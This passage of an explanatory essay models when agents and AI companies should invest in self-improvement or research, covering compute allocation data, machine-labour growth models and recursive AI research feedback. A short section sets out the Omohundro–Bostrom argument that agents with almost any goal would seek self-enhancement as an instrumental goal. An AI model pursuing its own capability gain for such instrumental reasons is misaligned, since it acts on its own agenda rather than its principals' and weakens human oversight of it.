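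The effect of rivals depends on what they threaten. If they might seize or destroy what the agent has built, the danger has the same effect as δ. One commenter on *Toy problem* describes an example from strategy games, where they sometimes build up production for too long and an attack catches them unprepared. If rivals instead reduce the price of any given capability by 10% a year, a company should add 10 percentage points to its discount rate, so competition again favours earlier use.

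The opposite holds if customers buy only from the leader, because a company that falls behind then earns nothing. Suppose a company's capability would grow by 50% a year if it put all its resources into research, with growth proportional to the resources used, while its rival's grows by 30%. To stay just ahead, the company needs to put about 60% of its resources into research every year and can use the rest to serve customers, instead of devoting everything to one use at a time.

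### Self-improvement as an instrumental goal

Neither stopping rule depends on what the agent wants. An agent that writes poems and one that makes paper clips should stop improving themselves at the same moment if they have the same growth rate, deadline and discount rate. This supports the argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and by Bostrom that agents with many different goals would seek cognitive enhancement because it helps achieve almost any goal. Self-improvement would then be an *instrumental goal*, one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else.

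Bostrom allows for exceptions where enhancement takes too much time or other resources, and the stopping rules show roughly how much is too much. An agent with a task due in an hour should improve itself first only if its capability doubles in less than about 42 minutes. An agent with no deadline should not improve itself if its growth rate is below its discount rate and will stay there. Even an agent that has good reason to improve itself now will later serve the same goal better by stopping, unless its growth never slows.

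The rules also assume that twice the ability is worth twice as much. This fails for an agent that only has to keep one room at 20 degrees, because more ability adds nothing once the agent can do that reliably.

One commenter on *The Math of When to Self-Improve* objects that self-improvement can also change what a person values. If each year of self-improvement carries a 10% chance that the agent will come to pursue something it now considers worthless, growth has to exceed the discount rate by ten percentage points to justify the risk. An agent that could not check its successor's goals would have reason to stop improving itself early, however much more capable the successor would be.

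### How AI companies divide their computing power

AI companies face a version of this choice because the same chips can run experiments or serve customers. The newest detailed figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in October 2026 ahead of a planned share sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, and the rest to free access to Claude. Anthropic served far more customers than before, but its spending on research computing grew about twice as fast as its spending on serving them.

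Research computing in turn divides into experiments, which help a company find out what to build, and final training runs, which produce the models it releases. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final runs 10%. They also cite similar ratios for Chinese companies. The OpenAI estimate predates the heavy use of AI agents to write research code, which has since become a third use of research computing.

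In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of research computing devoted to internal coding inference (running models to write and test code for the company's own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI cautioned that such figures don't measure research progress on their own, and it didn't publish the share itself. Since no share can exceed 100%, this one must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be small. Cunningham and colleagues assume spending on inference for research remains low compared with spending on staff and experiments, but they found no data on it.

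Later figures suggest the amounts are no longer trivial. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August, at customer prices. The research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have more demand than they can serve, so customer prices are a useful measure of the sales they give up when they use computing for research. OpenAI says demand for models is growing faster than capacity, and Tom's Hardware quotes a similar statement by Anthropic. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue from $2.4 billion of serving costs, or nearly $7 per dollar. If the customers it turned away would have paid as well as those it served, each dollar of computing kept for research cost it almost $7 in sales. The true figure is probably lower, since Anthropic might have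 to cut prices to sell much more.

Anthropic may accept such a cost because it expects very high returns from research. It may also fear falling behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement ("closing the loop"). If so, part of the research spending protects Anthropic's existing sales.

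Computing can move quickly between research projects. In August 2026, after OpenAI imposed security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in one set of training workloads fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing went to other models. OpenAI's researchers apparently had other experiments worth running, so the restricted work was not the only research that could compete with customers for chips.

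The split is still a poor test of the stopping rules, because serving customers both uses ability and pays for improvement. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, and it could spend that money on research. A company with no outside funds might have to serve customers first to grow at all, which reverses the order in the simple model. Customers can also supply data that improves the next model.

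Outside finance also blurs the comparison, because it lets a company do research before earning the money for it. Cunningham and colleagues say that investors, more than revenue, pay for AI companies' spending. This describes Anthropic less well than it used to. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, so revenue covered about 96% of operating costs. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. But revenue also helps attract outside finance, because strong sales persuade investors that the research will be profitable. Some of the money also circulates between Anthropic and its investors, since Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell Claude to their own customers.

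## Machine labour as a form of capital

OpenAI's research organization runs about three days of agent work for every day of human work, and it gets this labour by buying chips and electricity. In the past, investment could produce more machines but not more people to work with them, so the return on machines fell as a society accumulated them. If machines can do the work themselves, the return may stop falling.

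In slides from 2026, the economist Anton Korinek places this change in a longer history. Before industrialization, people could increase the supply of labour but not of land, so land was the bottleneck. In the industrial age, capital became reproducible and labour became the bottleneck. With AI, both capital and labour would be reproducible.

### Why the return on capital normally falls

A common production function for a whole economy is

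Y = A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more capital raises output by a third of 1%.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that the United States had $70 trillion of capital, $20 trillion of output and 180 million workers in 2019. With an exponent of 1/3 on capital, the marginal return before depreciation is a third of output per dollar of capital, or 9.5%. Doubling capital alone would raise output by only 26% and reduce the return to 6%. With eight times the capital, output would double and the return would fall to 2.4%.

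Suppose capital loses 5% of its value each year and people have a discount rate of 2%. By Ramsey's rule, they should stop adding capital once the return before depreciation falls to 7%, which happens when they have about 59% more capital than in 2019. Growth then ends unless technology improves. Trammell and Korinek say that technology has made workers in rich countries about 2% more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution, and this has kept further investment worthwhile.

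### When investment can buy workers

Now replace L with machine labour M, which investors can buy at a price of c per machine worker. The best division of a budget follows the exponents, with a third going to ordinary equipment and two-thirds to machine workers. A society that doubles its total capital W then doubles both. Since the exponents add up to one, output also doubles:

Y = B·W, where B is proportional to c^(−2/3)

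This is the linear case from the discussion of Ramsey's rule. B, the return before depreciation, doesn't fall as capital grows, because new equipment comes with new machine workers to use it.

A tenfold fall in the cost of machine labour raises the return, B, by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. The increase is less than tenfold because ordinary equipment costs as much as before. With the American figures, B is 37% if a machine worker costs $100,000 and 174% if it costs $10,000. If capital loses 10% of its value a year, ρ is 2% and θ is 2, consumption should grow by about 13% a year in the first case and 81% in the second. The share of output to invest falls from 61% to 52%, because replacing worn-out machines takes up less of a much larger output.

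Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar model to find out when growth would exceed 30% a year, which they call explosive. They set labour's exponent at 0.7 and estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain costs about $15,000. Explosive growth would then require a society to save 20% of its output, even with no technological progress.

The figure of $15,000 per machine worker looks too low on the paper's own assumptions. "Investing in Intelligence" prices a chip at $30,000, plus $30,000 of electricity over three years, and at the utilization it assumes, the chip does the work of about 1.6 brains, so a machine worker costs $37,500. The $15,000 is closer to the cost of one year's work, but the model needs the cost of the whole machine. At $37,500, the required saving rate is 38%. The paper cites a trend in which the price of computing power halves every two and a half years. If the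 whole cost followed it, a machine worker would cost $15,000 a little over three years later, so the mistake mainly affects the timing.

Robots could matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost about $100,000 each but leave them out of the calculation. If every machine worker needed one of these robots, society would have to save 94% of its output for the economy to grow by 30% a year, before accounting for depreciation.

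Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss the objection that machine workers differ from extra people because they don't add consumers. A population that doubles can consume twice as much of the same things, but if only the number of machines doubles, each person has to find uses for twice as much output. They accept that this would make explosive growth harder without new inventions, but point out that rich people already consume many times more than the average person with today's technology.

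### From helping workers to replacing them

Companies will buy machine workers only if the wages saved give a better return than ordinary equipment. In a model that Trammell and Korinek describe, with exponents of 1/3 on capital and 2/3 on labour, machine workers give the better return once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a machine worker. Americans had about $390,000 of capital per worker in 2019, so a machine that could do all of a person's work would have been worth building at any price below about $780,000, provided it lasted as long as other capital and cost little to run. As wages rise, companies can pay more for such machines. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation would eventually pay even if machine workers never became cheaper.

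Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models the change from ordinary computers, which make workers more productive, to intelligent machines, which can replace workers in any job. The elasticity of output is 0.5 for capital other than computers, 0.25 for labour and 0.02 for ordinary computers. These add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70%.

In the model, the price of computers halves every two years, a fall of about 35% a year (continuously compounded). A computer's buyer must earn enough from it to cover this loss of value as well as interest. At first, machine workers cost too much and nobody builds any. Wages rise with output per person during this phase, because computers complement labour. Once computers are cheap enough, companies buy machine workers as well.

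Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year and that the human population grows by 1.5%. Steady growth before and after the change is then

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.52) = 4.3%

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.77) = 45%

In the second line, cheaper computers lower the cost of all labour, so the exponent on computers rises from 0.02 to 0.27. Investment can also increase every input named in the model, which reduces the divisor from 0.48 to 0.23. The economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

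Almost all of this depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling after the change, growth would be 1% divided by 0.23, or 4.3% a year, the same as before. Because Hanson's exponents add up to less than one, investment in machine workers still has diminishing returns, which falling prices have to offset.

The 45% growth rate doesn't depend on how much people want to save, but the share of output they invest does. By Ramsey's rule, a society with θ = 2 and ρ = 2% would need a return of about 90% to accept consumption growing this fast, and it would invest roughly 40% of its output. With θ = 1, it would accept about half that return, build up more capital and invest around 75%.

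In this economy, a machine can do any job a person can, so nobody pays a person more than the machine would cost. Wages therefore halve every two years along with computer prices, and they could fall below what a person needs to live. People who own a fixed share of the capital still get richer. The result changes if some jobs remain for humans only, for example because customers want a human to serve them. If those jobs have an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months and wages rise with output.

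Hanson also considers a version in which computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Each job makes the others more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time before they fall. The change could still be quick. Suppose jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and that advantage is three times larger three-quarters of the way up the ranking than a quarter of the way up. If output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters in about four years.

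To keep his estimates conservative, Hanson normally assumes that technology improves at the same pace however fast the economy grows. When he lets it improve with production experience instead, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth accelerates forever. Such a small change matters so much because his calibration attributes all technological progress to experience, which puts the economy close to this threshold before machines replace anyone.

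### Acceleration with and without an infinity

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, define a Type I explosion as growth that accelerates forever while output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date.

Their example of a Type I explosion is the linear economy Y = B·K, in which machines make all goods and technology raises B at a constant rate. Suppose B starts at 30% and grows by 2% a year, and each year society invests 30% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear. Output grows by 6% a year at first, by 15% after 35 years, when B has doubled, and by 33% after 70 years.

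For a Type II explosion, machines also have to produce new ideas. Better technology then raises output, some of the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines improve technology further. The effect on growth depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If people still do all the production and machines do all the research, output reaches infinity only if r is above one. Trammell and Korinek cite an economy-wide estimate of about a third for r.

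An explosion doesn't necessarily require full automation of either activity. Aghion and colleagues give a condition for economies in which machines do a share α of the tasks in production and a share x of those in research. In its simplest form, output reaches infinity if

α + x·r > 1

If r is a third and α is also a third, about today's share of income from capital, even fully automated research is not enough, because the sum is only 0.67. If machines do 90% of production tasks and half of research, the sum is 1.07 and output reaches infinity although people still do a tenth of production. (Charles Jones later marked an error in the published proof of the condition, and Trammell supplied a correct one.)

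The condition assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so each task's share of spending stays constant as machines get cheaper. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks left to people could hold back the whole economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such "weak links".

An explosion in intelligence might not cause an explosion in output. In another of Aghion and colleagues' examples, AI improves itself until it becomes infinitely intelligent at a finite date. But production also requires physical tasks, so the effect on output may be modest unless the AI discovers how to make those tasks far more productive.

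### Increasing returns and the saving rate

The feedback from research can produce an infinity because many people can use the same idea at once. To double output with existing technology, a society has to build a second set of factories and machine workers, but both sets can use the same designs. If it also doubles its research effort, the designs improve and output more than doubles. With r = 0.32, doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25%, so output becomes about 2.5 times as large.

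Erdil and Besiroglu work out what such increasing returns imply for growth. They assume that investment can increase every input, and that society invests a constant share s of its output in a way that keeps the inputs in the same proportions. Let X be the combined quantity of inputs. If output is proportional to X^d, then

dX/dt = s·b·X^d

where b is a constant. This has the same form as the growth equation for intelligence, with d in place of p, so growth is hyperbolic if d is above one.

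If d = 1.2, there is no depreciation, and the inputs initially grow by 5% a year, then output initially grows by 6% a year. The formula for the date of infinity gives 1/(0.2 × 5%), or 100 years. Doubling the saving rate doubles initial growth and shortens the time to 50 years. The table compares this with smaller exponents.

| Exponent d | Growth of inputs: start, year 40 | With twice the saving: start, year 40 | Date of infinity, before and after |
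| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 5%, 3.6% | 10%, 5.6% | Never, never |
| 1.0 | 5%, 5% | 10%, 10% | Never, never |
| 1.2 | 5%, 8.3% | 10%, 50% | 100 years, 50 years |

Returns to scale therefore determine whether output becomes infinite in finite time, while the saving rate affects only when this happens. Any constant saving rate above zero is enough if d = 1.2, but no saving rate is enough if d = 0.8.

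Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their saving rule may not be the best, but argue that a feasible path to hyperbolic growth is enough unless markets fail badly. Ramsey's rule supports this argument when θ is above one. As growth accelerates and the return rises, the best saving rate approaches 1/θ, as in the linear case, or 50% if θ is 2.

As in Hanson's fast mode, investors save less if they receive only part of the return. If d is 1.2 and they receive only the return on their own machines, which is 1/1.2 of the total, their saving rate tends to 42%. The lower saving rate delays the date of infinity but doesn't prevent it.

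A worse market failure could make growth taper off even as automation speeds up research. An inventor profits from an innovation only until someone else makes a better one. In another model by Aghion and colleagues, automation speeds up the first step of each innovation, but people still have to complete the second. As innovations follow each other faster, the inventor has less time to earn back the cost of that human work. In the limit, where no time passes between innovations, human research earns nothing, so people stop doing it and growth tapers off. Research that is extremely productive for society may therefore be a bad investment for the company that pays for it.

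Some historical evidence supports the theory of increasing returns. The economist Michael Kremer, whose work Trammell and Korinek describe, explained the acceleration of population growth over the past million years with a similar feedback, in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas. Once people stopped having more children as they grew richer, labour no longer grew with output and the feedback weakened. Erdil and Besiroglu think the theory fits this history moderately well, though they note disagreement over how reliable the ancient data are.

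### What the models predict

Trammell and Korinek published their review in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. Their September 2025 revision sorts the models by how well machines can replace people and by whether another input, such as land, limits output. The table shows their long-run results for an economy in which machines take over production but technology keeps advancing at its own pace.

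| What machines can do | Growth | Capital's share of income | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace people well but not perfectly | Accelerates without limit | Towards 100% | Accelerate too |
| Replace people perfectly | Accelerates without limit | Towards 100% | Stagnate |
| Build more machines, while people are still needed for consumer goods | Accelerates without limit | Roughly constant | Accelerate too |
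| Replace people well but not perfectly, with limited land | Faster but steady | Towards about 95% | Rise or fall |
| Replace people perfectly, with limited land | Faster but steady | Towards about 95% | Fall towards zero |

The 95% comes from Trammell and Korinek's estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. If technology improves by 1% a year, raising capital's share from a third to 95% would raise steady growth from 1.5% to 20%, though land would still prevent growth from accelerating forever. If machines also do research, growth might become infinite despite the limit that land imposes. With α at 95% and r at a third, machines would need to do only about 15% of the research for this to happen.

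In the third row, the return on investment depends on what people want to buy with the proceeds. Suppose the number of machines grows by 30% a year, but making consumer goods still requires people, and the output of those goods has an elasticity of 1/3 with respect to capital. Consumption then grows by only 10% a year, and the price of a machine in terms of consumer goods falls by 20% a year. Someone who saves by owning machines has to subtract that loss from the return.

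Wages vary more than growth across these models. When machines aren't perfect substitutes for people, they make human labour scarce relative to capital, which raises wages. Limited land counteracts this, because each extra machine on the same land adds less output than the last. If land earns 5% of income and technology improves only the machines, wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. Wages can fall even without a shortage of land, if better robots attract investment that would otherwise have gone into equipment for workers.

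Automating research alone has a smaller long-run effect if r is below one. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if r is a third, the long-run growth rate of technology rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Research would speed up much more at first, while capital moved rapidly into it, and this could lead to the invention of machines that automate production.

As of 2025, they saw no sign in the economic data that automation had reached this point. Capital and labour still complemented each other, growth was not rising, and capital's share of income had increased only modestly. An acceleration that began in production should show up in these figures early, but one that began in AI research might not show up until it was well advanced.

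## AI research that speeds up AI research

An AI company can improve its software by hiring more researchers or by running its own models as researchers on chips it already has. If the models can do the work, each software improvement also increases the number of researchers. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

### Jones's research equation

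Most economic models of this feedback start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·E^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, E is research effort, and δ is a constant for how productive research is.

The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for duplicated work. If λ = 0.8, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time increases the flow of improvements by only 74%, because some of them try the same ideas or get in each other's way.

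The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of software:

g = δ·E^λ·A^(−β)

If β = 1 and the research team stays the same size, the growth rate halves each time the software doubles in efficiency. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Later gains take more work because each discovery can be made only once.

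To see the combined effect of the two exponents, we can add up research over time. The equation implies that

A^β = A₀^β + βδ·(the sum of E^λ over all past years)

Suppose research effort doubles at regular intervals for a long time. The sum then grows by a factor of 2^λ in each interval, and A grows by a factor of 2^(λ/β). The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, r is 0.8, and each doubling of effort makes software 74% more efficient. r is the ratio of two growth rates, so economists can estimate it from past data, as Cunningham and colleagues do.

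Although other research equations exist, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* lists studies of automated research going back to 2019 and notes that nearly all of them use an equation of Jones's type. The studies therefore agree that r is the crucial number partly because they start from the same type of equation.

### Software that supplies its own researchers

Now suppose AI does all the research. A company has H chips and uses a share s of them to run AI researchers. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips, so research effort is

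E = sHA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·(sH)^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Better software now speeds up its own growth by adding researchers, which contributes λ to the exponent, and slows it by leaving harder problems, which subtracts β. With a fixed number of chips, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, which means r is above one. Each doubling of research effort then produces more than one doubling of software, which provides more than enough new researchers for the next doubling.

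The table shows three cases, all with λ = 0.8, a fixed number of chips and initial software growth of 100% a year (continuously compounded).

| Years until software is | β = 0.6 (r = 1.33) | β = 0.8 (r = 1) | β = 1 (r = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times as efficient | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 4 times | 1.21 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 8 times | 1.70 | 2.08 | 2.58 |
| 1,024 times | 3.75 | 6.93 | 15 |
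| About a million times | 4.69 | 13.9 | 75 |
| Infinitely efficient | 5 | Never | Never |

When β = 0.6, successive doublings take about 0.65, 0.56 and 0.49 years. Each takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take five years in total. When β = 1, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in 15 years, so progress can be large even when r is below one.

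The date of infinity depends on λ − β as well as on r. If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.3, r is still 1.33, but λ − β is only 0.1, so the same initial growth leads to infinity after ten years instead of five.

The research share s affects only the pace of growth. Doubling s multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, or 1.74 when λ = 0.8, and shortens the time the model takes to reach infinity from five years to 2.9. Because s doesn't change the exponent on A, raising it can't make growth accelerate forever on fixed chips if r is below one.

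Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a model that includes a delay between an improvement and its use in research. He compares how much an improvement raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes further progress. The ratio of the two determines whether small gains grow or shrink over successive development cycles. If we apply his definitions to the equation above, this ratio is λ/β. In his model, more computing power, money or staff can speed up progress without changing whether gains grow or shrink.

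### Growth when r is below one

If the number of chips also grows, software growth need not fade even when r is below one. Suppose chips increase at a rate n and s stays constant. Research effort then grows at n + g, and each percentage point of growth in effort eventually adds r points to software growth. The growth rate settles where g = r(n + g), or

g = rn/(1 − r)

If the number of chips grows at rate n and r = 0.8, software improves at a rate of 4n. A team of human researchers growing at rate n would improve software at 0.8n, so using AI researchers makes software growth five times faster.

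The same formula gives Trammell and Korinek's result for the whole economy, where automating research raises technology growth from a third to half of population growth. The gain is much smaller there because they assume r is a third. At r = 0.9, the formula gives a growth rate of nine times n. The rate goes to infinity as r approaches one, so a small error in measuring r matters most near that threshold.

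The world's computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to a figure Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If that continued and r were 0.8, software efficiency would eventually double every 53 days. Companies can't add chips at this rate indefinitely, because that pace depends partly on rising spending. But while it lasts, AI progress could be extremely fast even if r is below one.

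Growth can also accelerate for years before it levels off. Suppose λ = 0.8, β = 1 and chips increase by 30% a year. If software growth starts at 30% a year, it reaches 60% after about four and a half years and 90% after nine, and it eventually approaches a limit of 120%. Someone looking only at software growth during those nine years could easily mistake it for the start of hyperbolic growth.

### How many chips to use for research

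Chips that run research can't serve customers. To find the best division between the two uses, suppose a company's output is (1 − s)HA, the work its non-research chips do with current software, and the company wants to maximize the present value of this output at an interest rate i. Assume also that r is below one and that growth has settled at the rate above.

If the company uses 1% more chips for research during one short period, it loses 1% of s·HA in output for that period. In return, the flow of improvements rises by λ%, which raises the level of software by λg% for each year the period lasts.

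This advantage in software then changes in value over time. Output grows at n + g, so a given percentage advantage becomes worth more each year. But the advantage itself shrinks at (β − λ)g a year, because harder problems outweigh the extra AI researchers when r is below one. Since growth has settled, (β − λ)g equals λn. After discounting at i, the advantage is worth (1 − s)HA/(i − n − g + λn) for each unit. At the best research share, the loss equals the gain:

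s = λg(1 − s)/(i − n − g + λn)

or, rearranged,

s/(1 − s) = λg/(i − n − g + λn)

With λ = 0.8, chips growing by 2% a year and an interest rate of 15%, the best shares are as follows.

| r | Software growth | Best research share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 4.7% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 8.0% | 49% |
| 0.85 | 11.3% | 74% |

The best share rises with r for two reasons. Research produces faster software growth, which increases the numerator. Output also grows faster, so improvements found today apply to much more work later, which reduces the denominator. A higher interest rate lowers the best share. At a 30% interest rate, the best share for r = 0.8 is 23% instead of 49%.

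The research share, s, affects the level of software but not its eventual growth rate. The level is proportional to s^(r/(1−r)), so doubling s eventually doubles it if r = 0.5 but multiplies it by 16 if r = 0.8. With chips growing by 2% a year, the first two of the four extra doublings at r = 0.8 take about 35 years, which is why the interest rate matters so much.

The company divides its chips between research and customers even though it has no preference for steady output. Its growth rises less than proportionally with research effort (λ is below one) because some simultaneous work is duplicated, so it gets more from the same chips by spreading research over time than by running a crash programme. This differs from the case of the agents that should improve themselves first and only then work, whose growth was proportional to their effort.

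The formula requires i to be greater than n + g. As i falls towards that limit, the best share rises towards r, so it is always below r. If i is below the limit, every constant share has an infinite present value and the formula gives no answer, as in Ramsey's problem with θ = 0.5. With r = 0.8 and i = 10%, the number of chips must grow by less than 2% a year, so the formula suits a distant, settled future better than a chip boom. It also assumes that the company receives the whole benefit of its research, but rivals may copy its findings.

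### Whether more copies mean more research

Under the equation E = sHA, a million copies of a weak researcher are equivalent to a smaller number of strong ones. Tadepalli objects that under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency at those tasks, and finds that acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough.

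If researchers need to test ideas on models near the frontier, the experimental part of their research effort depends on how many such tests they can run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures this by dividing a company's research computing by the computing needed to train its frontier model. Suppose a company has enough for 100 full-size tests. Doubling software efficiency makes each test do twice as much, but the frontier model improves by the same amount, so the company can still run only 100 tests at the new frontier. Better software therefore doesn't increase the experimental part of research effort unless researchers learn to draw conclusions from smaller tests.

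A constant λ also implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. A good simulator might let them run the tests in parallel, but someone has to develop it first.

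Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and assumes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology to coordinate them. Suppose this technology is the limit in Jones's equation, and the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once grows by φ% when software improves by 1%. Growth then accelerates only if φr is above one. With r = 1.33, φ must exceed 0.75. If φ is 0.9, growth still accelerates but more slowly than in the standard model, and if φ is 0.75, growth is exponential.

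Trammell believes a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a lack of ways to coordinate them. If so, past data on r provide little evidence about φ, and coordination might start to limit progress only after automation had greatly increased the number of researchers. AI researchers could be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and records immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain, but not to let the number of useful copies grow without limit. He still expects automation to produce a technological explosion eventually, so his argument is mainly about when it would happen. To measure the limit, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and observing when additional agents stop helping.

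### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

In the models so far, the number of chips is either fixed or grows at a given rate. But AI researchers could also design better chips, and an economy that grows faster because of AI could afford more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine these effects in a model of an economy with many kinds of research, where progress in one can make the others more productive. They find that growth accelerates without limit if technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

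A small version with three loops shows how feedback adds up. Let X be the growth rate of AI labour. It is the sum of three growth rates, those of software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending on chips. Assume that each task keeps a constant share of costs, that the number of human researchers is fixed, and that AI does a share a of the tasks in some field of research. Research effort in that field then grows at aX, and its technology eventually grows at raX. Call the values for software r₁ and a₁, and those for hardware r₂ and a₂. If spending on chips keeps pace with output, and output grows by mX, then going once around all the loops multiplies X by

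r₁a₁ + r₂a₂ + m

If this number is above one, no steady growth rate is possible and growth accelerates. If AI does all the software research and the other two loops are absent, the condition reduces to r > 1.

For example, suppose AI does all software research with r₁ = 0.8 and 5% of hardware research with r₂ = 4. Suppose it also does 5% of the tasks in ordinary production, which makes m about 0.05 if capital keeps pace with output. The loops have strengths of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05. None would accelerate growth by itself, but their sum, 1.05, is just enough to do so.

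In larger networks, progress in one field may help some fields more than others, so simple addition no longer works. Economists instead put the strength of each link in a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the whole network multiplies growth each time around. The threshold is again one. In the example with three loops, the largest eigenvalue equals the sum, 1.05.

Davidson and colleagues estimate the strength of the links using labour's share of income, past returns to research and the share of tasks that AI does. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for growth to accelerate without limit. At 8%, the steady growth rate of output would be twice as high as without AI. The effect rises this steeply because, as with rn/(1 − r), feedback close to the threshold takes a long time to die out.

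"Investing in Intelligence" also finds that the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research therefore moves the economy about ten times as far towards the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches infinity within six years.

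These figures assume that each task keeps a constant share of costs, which rules out the possibility that slow human work slows everything else. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. In a version of the model that includes them, growth can still accelerate, but only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also note that an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach infinity. The 13% result therefore does not imply that growth would explode soon after AI had taken over that share of work.

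Studies of a single sector can reach more cautious conclusions because they leave out the network's other loops. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one on its own. With help from other loops, even a sector with low returns to research can take part in an acceleration. Based on judgment rather than statistical estimation, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a chance of about 50% that software feedback alone would sustain acceleration, about 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for producing more chips. It considers acceleration more likely still when all three work together.

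Separate companies can also form a network if they learn from each other's discoveries. An improvement at one company raises productivity at a second, whose discoveries then help the first. Burtsev shows that the industry as a whole can therefore be above the threshold even when each company on its own is below it. A company that measured only its own feedback could miss that the industry had crossed the threshold.

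### The time around the loop

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous. Ord objects that this makes infinite growth look too easy, for two separate reasons. (He uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, his r is 1.2, whereas λ/β is 1.33. Both are one at the threshold.)

One reason is that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity on any date, as it does under the equation

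dA/dt = A·log A

With time in years and natural logarithms, software efficiency then squares about every eight months. It goes from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, but never becomes infinite. Ord suggests that this could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, perhaps because they learned a little from each other.

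Measurements might not reveal the difference. In this example, a 1% increase in software efficiency raises the flow of improvements by about 1.14% when A is 1,000 and by about 1.07% when A is a million. The increase is always above 1%, so an economist who fitted Jones's equation at any point would conclude that r was above one and calculate a date when A becomes infinite, even though it never does.

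Ord admits that such equations cover only a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth. His other reason is more important because it applies to any feedback that works in rounds. Capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the length of a round, which Ord calls the *generation time*, shrinks towards zero. If the generation time stays constant, capability can still grow faster than any exponential.

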